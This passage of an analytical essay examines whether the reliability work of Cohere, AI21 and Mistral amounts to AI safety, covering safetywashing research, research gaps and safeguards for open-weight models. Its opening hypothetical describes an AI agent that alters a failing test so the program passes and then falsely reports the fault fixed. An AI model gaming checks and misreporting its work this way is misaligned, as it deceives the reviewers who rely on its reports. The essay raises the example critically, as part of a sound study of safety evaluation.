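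Suppose a company asks an AI agent to repair a program that fails a test. The agent cannot find the fault, so it changes the test until the program passes. It then reports, "The fault is fixed", and cites a log showing that all 212 tests passed. The log is real, and a reviewer who opens it will probably accept the claim. But the claim is false, and it is also dishonest if the model internally represents that the fault is still there.

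The problem is harder when the question is about the model's aims. If a manager asks the agent why it changed the test, no document contains the answer. The agent can cite the instructions it received, but these show what the company wanted rather than what training led the model to pursue. Menick and colleagues acknowledge a smaller version of this limit when they write that their method does not guarantee that a quotation reflects the reason the model made a claim. The experiment that planted stray phrases for Cohere's Command R+ to cite suggests that the problem also occurs in practice.

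A perfect record on questions about documents is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave when it has tools, a goal and no reviewer. Better evidence would come from testing whether the model behaves differently when it seems to be observed, or from examining its internal workings. Cohere, AI21 and Mistral include neither in what they sell as reliability.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

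The harshest criticism of the reliability framing is that it presents ordinary product improvement as safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing, and they developed a way to measure how easily a safety test can be misused this way. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the weighted sum along which the models differed most:

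ability of model i = w₁z_i1 + w₂z_i2 + … + w₁₂z_i12

Here z_i1 is model i's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The single combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test scores.

Ren and colleagues then compared the ranking by ability with the ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation. If there are n models with no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

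ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

For example, suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative one would mean that abler models tend to do worse on safety. These are some of the results, with higher scores always meaning safer:

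| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
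| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between the tests of general ability was 67.5%, so TruthfulQA tracks general ability at least as closely as a typical one of those tests does. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and announce progress on safety without having done any safety research. The same criticism applies to a vendor that cites more accurate answers as proof of safer AI.

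The charge is weaker for the narrower skills that grounding needs. On Vectara's leaderboards, some small models were at least as faithful as much larger ones, and Cohere's Command A was slightly worse than its less capable predecessor at declining questions that the documents couldn't answer. These comparisons are too few to establish a correlation, but they suggest that faithfulness takes separate work. The QuALITY result is evidence against this, because QuALITY also tests reading and had the highest correlation in the table. However, it rewards hard inferences about a text, while a faithfulness test mainly penalises additions to it.

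The models Ren and colleagues tested ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and a range that wide tends to raise correlations. The link between ability and truthfulness may be looser among today's leading models. A skill that improves with ability can still be well worth having. The correlation only means that the skill will probably improve without special effort, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere.

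The same criticism also applies to the larger labs. MT-Bench is a common test of alignment with human preferences, and researchers have used QuALITY in work on supervising models that know more than people do. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the research called alignment is also open to safetywashing. Cohere, AI21 and Mistral may have stretched the word "safety", but they were not the first to do so.

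### What the market leaves undone

Customers would have got grounded answers and private deployment without any appeal to safety, because banks ask for both and larger labs also sell cited answers. On this count, the companies deserve little extra credit for their products. The more interesting question is which parts of reliability the market neglects.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance, or with risks that appear once people use a product, such as persuasion, misinformation and hallucination. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have the best data on such harms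 but the least reason to publish it, because it could help people who sue them.

This supports the claim that reliability in daily use is a neglected part of safety, but hallucination is the least neglected part of reliability. Adjusted for shared authorship, the companies had 24 papers on accuracy and the universities 28, although the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. On misinformation, the companies had 8 and the universities 53.

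The counts are also rough, because Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords. Their accuracy keywords include "hallucinations" and "factual error". Unless the search allowed for variants, it would have missed WebGPT, whose abstract contains "factual accuracy", and GopherCite, whose abstract contains "hallucinate". The true share of such work is probably higher than 4%.

Specialist vendors work closely with banks and manufacturers, so they seem well placed to fill the gap. But with private deployment only the customers can see the failures, and they have their own reasons not to disclose them. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted researchers access to privacy-protected logs, with legal protection for both sides. For private deployments, the customers would also have to take part.

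As a smaller first step, Cohere or Mistral could publish how often citations fail in real use, with the consent of a few customers. Customers already pay for citations without seeing that number, so neither company has had much commercial reason to produce it. This reliability work would have a strong claim to count as safety work by every test except severity, and it might meet that test too in a hospital.

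### Leaving severe risks to larger labs

A defender of the companies can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that catastrophic risk is a job for the largest labs. This argument is sensible only while the smaller developers' models lack dangerous capabilities and the larger labs' findings can be applied to those models.

Ren and colleagues' results bear on the capability condition both now and in the future. The correlation of −87.5% for biosecurity means that more capable models almost always had more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer that keeps improving its models' general ability can't assume they will lack this knowledge, although it can try to remove it. Mistral's models were already among the most capable open models tested in 2024, and its Mixtral 8x22B had a higher capability score than Meta's Llama 3 70B.

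The condition largely holds for AI21, which has stopped selling language models. It may hold for Cohere, but the company has published no test of dangerous capabilities that would let outsiders check. Mistral has the weakest claim, since it advertises Large 4's ability to find flaws in real software and prove that they exist.

Whether the larger labs' findings can be used depends on where a model runs:

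| Safeguard | Vendor's servers | Customer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Works | Works | Works, but nobody can reverse a bad release |
| Training to refuse | Works imperfectly | Works imperfectly if the customer leaves it alone | Users can often remove it |
| Monitoring requests | The vendor can do it | Only the customer can do it | Users can choose not to do it |

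Testing before release is the only measure that helps wherever the model runs, so the companies' missing or thin frameworks are harder to excuse. Customers who use a larger lab's hosted model through Cohere's North platform are better off because that lab's safeguards may come with the model.

Timing matters as well. A larger lab has to discover a problem, publish a remedy and leave smaller developers time to apply it before their own models reach the same level:

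time to publish + time to apply < gap between the models

The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If a lab takes four months to publish a remedy and a small developer takes three more to apply it, a developer whose model is four months behind would go three months without the remedy. Strauss and colleagues cite evidence that companies increasingly keep their research internal, which delays publication further or prevents it. Mensch's plan to catch up with the American labs would also leave less time for a remedy to arrive, because it would shorten the gap.

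The companies do take some part in shared work. Cohere is among the industry reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. Mistral and AI21 aren't on that list, but neither is OpenAI, so their absence means little. Marie Pellat of Mistral and 19 others co-wrote *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety. Reviewing and co-writing reports is useful, but it falls well short of an arrangement in which larger labs test smaller developers' models or share unpublished remedies. Without one, the division of labour depends mostly on the hope that others will finish the necessary research in time.

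### If dangerous models are widely available anyway

The best argument for giving reliability a larger place in safety starts from the expectation that highly capable models will remain widely available. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) hold this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They therefore favour many defences at once, including alignment and resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They consider resilience the most neglected of these defences.

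On this view, some Cohere and Mistral products are close to the centre of safety. Finding and fixing software flaws, as AISLE's products do, gives attackers fewer ways to break in, whichever model they use. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep working when a supplier fails. Citations help institutions keep people who can check a machine's work, at least if those people continue to check it.

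However, the argument does not excuse a company from the other defences. Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to supplement alignment. Wide availability is also partly a result of developers' decisions. When Mistral publishes a model's weights, it adds to the availability that makes resilience so necessary, even if other open models already account for most of it.

The gains and losses from one company's choices can be compared with a simple formula. If three defences work independently, the chance that a request for help with an attack ends in serious harm is

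P(harm) = P(model helps) × P(monitoring misses it) × P(society fails to contain it)

Suppose these chances are 20%, 10% and 50%, which multiply to 1%. A company that makes society twice as good at containing attacks halves the last chance to 25% and the total to 0.5%. But if nobody monitors the company's product, the second chance rises to 100% and the total to 5%. Society would be more resilient, but each such request would be five times as likely as before to end in serious harm. A customer that monitored its own system as well as the vendor would could bring the total back to 0.5%, so a vendor selling dangerous capabilities for private deployment has good reason to make such monitoring a condition of sale.
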